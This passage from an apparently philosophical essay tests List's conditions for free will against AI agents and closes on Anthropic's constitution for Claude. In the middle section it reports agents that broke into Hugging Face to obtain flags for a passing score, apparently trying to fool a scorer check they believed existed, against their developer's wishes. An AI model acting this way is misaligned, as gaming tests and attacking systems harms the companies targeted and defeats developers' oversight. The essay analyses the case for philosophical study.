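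Their objection also applies only to how engineers currently build machines. They accept that a machine that used chance the way living things do could become a responsible agent, and they want governments to regulate research that might produce one by accident.

### Changing one's own ends

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List confuses functional autonomy with the more robust free will that can make someone responsible. A system has functional autonomy if explanations in terms of goals and choices work well for it, and List's three conditions, it says, establish only this. On this view, robust free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate ends in light of what one values, which in turn requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment and gratitude. The paper concludes that no current AI system has robust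 free will.

The accusation of confusion is partly unfair. List says explicitly that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires the capacity for moral thought. He thinks great apes probably have free will but aren't morally responsible. He also argues that companies and other organised groups can have free will, so he isn't giving machines special treatment.

The critics' objection about goals is stronger. List's conditions don't require an agent to be able to question its goals, so Voyager could satisfy them while being unable to give up exploration. Some people will find that too weak to call free will. List might answer that an agent can freely choose how to pursue a fixed goal, and that being able to revise its goals would make it freer. The disagreement is then partly about how much freedom an agent needs before we call it free will.

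It is less clear that revising one's goals requires consciousness. A system could in principle find that one of its goals conflicts with the others and drop it without feeling anything. The critics would say that such a system changes its goals without valuing anything. That objection raises again the dispute over whether anything can matter to an agent that doesn't feel.

They also have a practical worry, that developers will escape blame by pointing to the free will of their products. Martela's example of the dog owner answers this worry in principle, because the agent's responsibility doesn't cancel the developer's. But it may not protect people much in practice, since a company facing a lawsuit has an obvious motive to blame the agent.

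### Testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a better test of List's conditions than Voyager, because they did things their developer didn't want, and investigators looked into why.

*Intentional agency.* The agents seem to have had the goal of getting a passing score and the apparently false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. It is hard to explain why they tried to fool a check that didn't exist unless we say they believed it existed.

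Sceptics doubt that language models have beliefs, because a model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts. Some describe such a model as a "stochastic parrot" that only produces statistically likely text. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that training a model to predict text could give it beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They regard the question as largely empirical. Researchers have found representations of places and dates inside language models, which supports their view without proving it.

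It is also unclear what the agent was. Many agents ran on the same weights, which can produce very different characters. List holds that free will would belong to the whole system that makes choices, not to the computer running it. This suggests counting each run, with its own instructions and memory, as a separate agent, but it is odd to blame an agent that ceases to exist when its task ends.

*Alternative possibilities.* An agent that had worked out how to produce the flag could have submitted it, told OpenAI that the task was impossible, or attacked the scorer. About 500 of the agents that were in contact with one another did not join the attack. We would expect this if an agent's goals and beliefs left it more than one option, but it isn't proof, because the agents that stayed out may have had different tasks or read different messages. An incompatibilist will add that each agent's weights,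 text and random numbers allowed it only one option.

*Causal control.* The first of List's two statements would be that the agents would not have attacked if they had not believed in the check. METR's account makes this plausible for many of them, since they already had a way to produce flags. But nobody has reported rerunning the test with only that belief removed. OpenAI's later experiments with its customers' usual instructions and software show that the behaviour depended on the agents' situation, but the new setup might have changed their goals, their beliefs or something else.

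The number of agents that behaved alike gives some support to the second statement, that the same belief would lead to the same action in similar circumstances. But the agents were in contact, so they may have copied one another. In a more direct test of a similar point, researchers changed Claude's internal plan for a rhyming word, and the line usually changed to match. Nobody has published a test like that for a decision to attack a company.

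The case that these agents acted on goals and beliefs is fairly strong, and the case that those goals and beliefs controlled their actions is plausible but incomplete. Whether they had alternatives depends almost entirely on whether List is right about what an alternative is. If he is, they probably had a limited form of free will while they were executing their programs and defeating their developer's intentions.

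### What Anthropic hopes for Claude

Some developers now want their models to have a kind of freedom. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that it hopes Claude's choices can be its own even though training shaped them, and that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes Claude will be free in the sense that its actions and attitudes are a coherent, rational expression of who it is, and that it endorses them.

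This is a developer's hope for its product and is no evidence that Claude is free. It reflects a view of freedom close to Harry Frankfurt's, in which freedom depends on whether an agent identifies with the motives it acts on, wherever they came from. If the hope came true, Claude would be doing what its builder intended and would also be free in Frankfurt's sense.

But training can produce the endorsement as well as the values. Sally woke up endorsing the values the psychologists had given her, and most people don't think this made her free. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training on the document influences whether Claude agrees with it, so it does not treat this agreement as strong evidence that the document is right. It would be better evidence if Claude could find good reasons to reject some part of the document and Anthropic sometimes changed it as a result.
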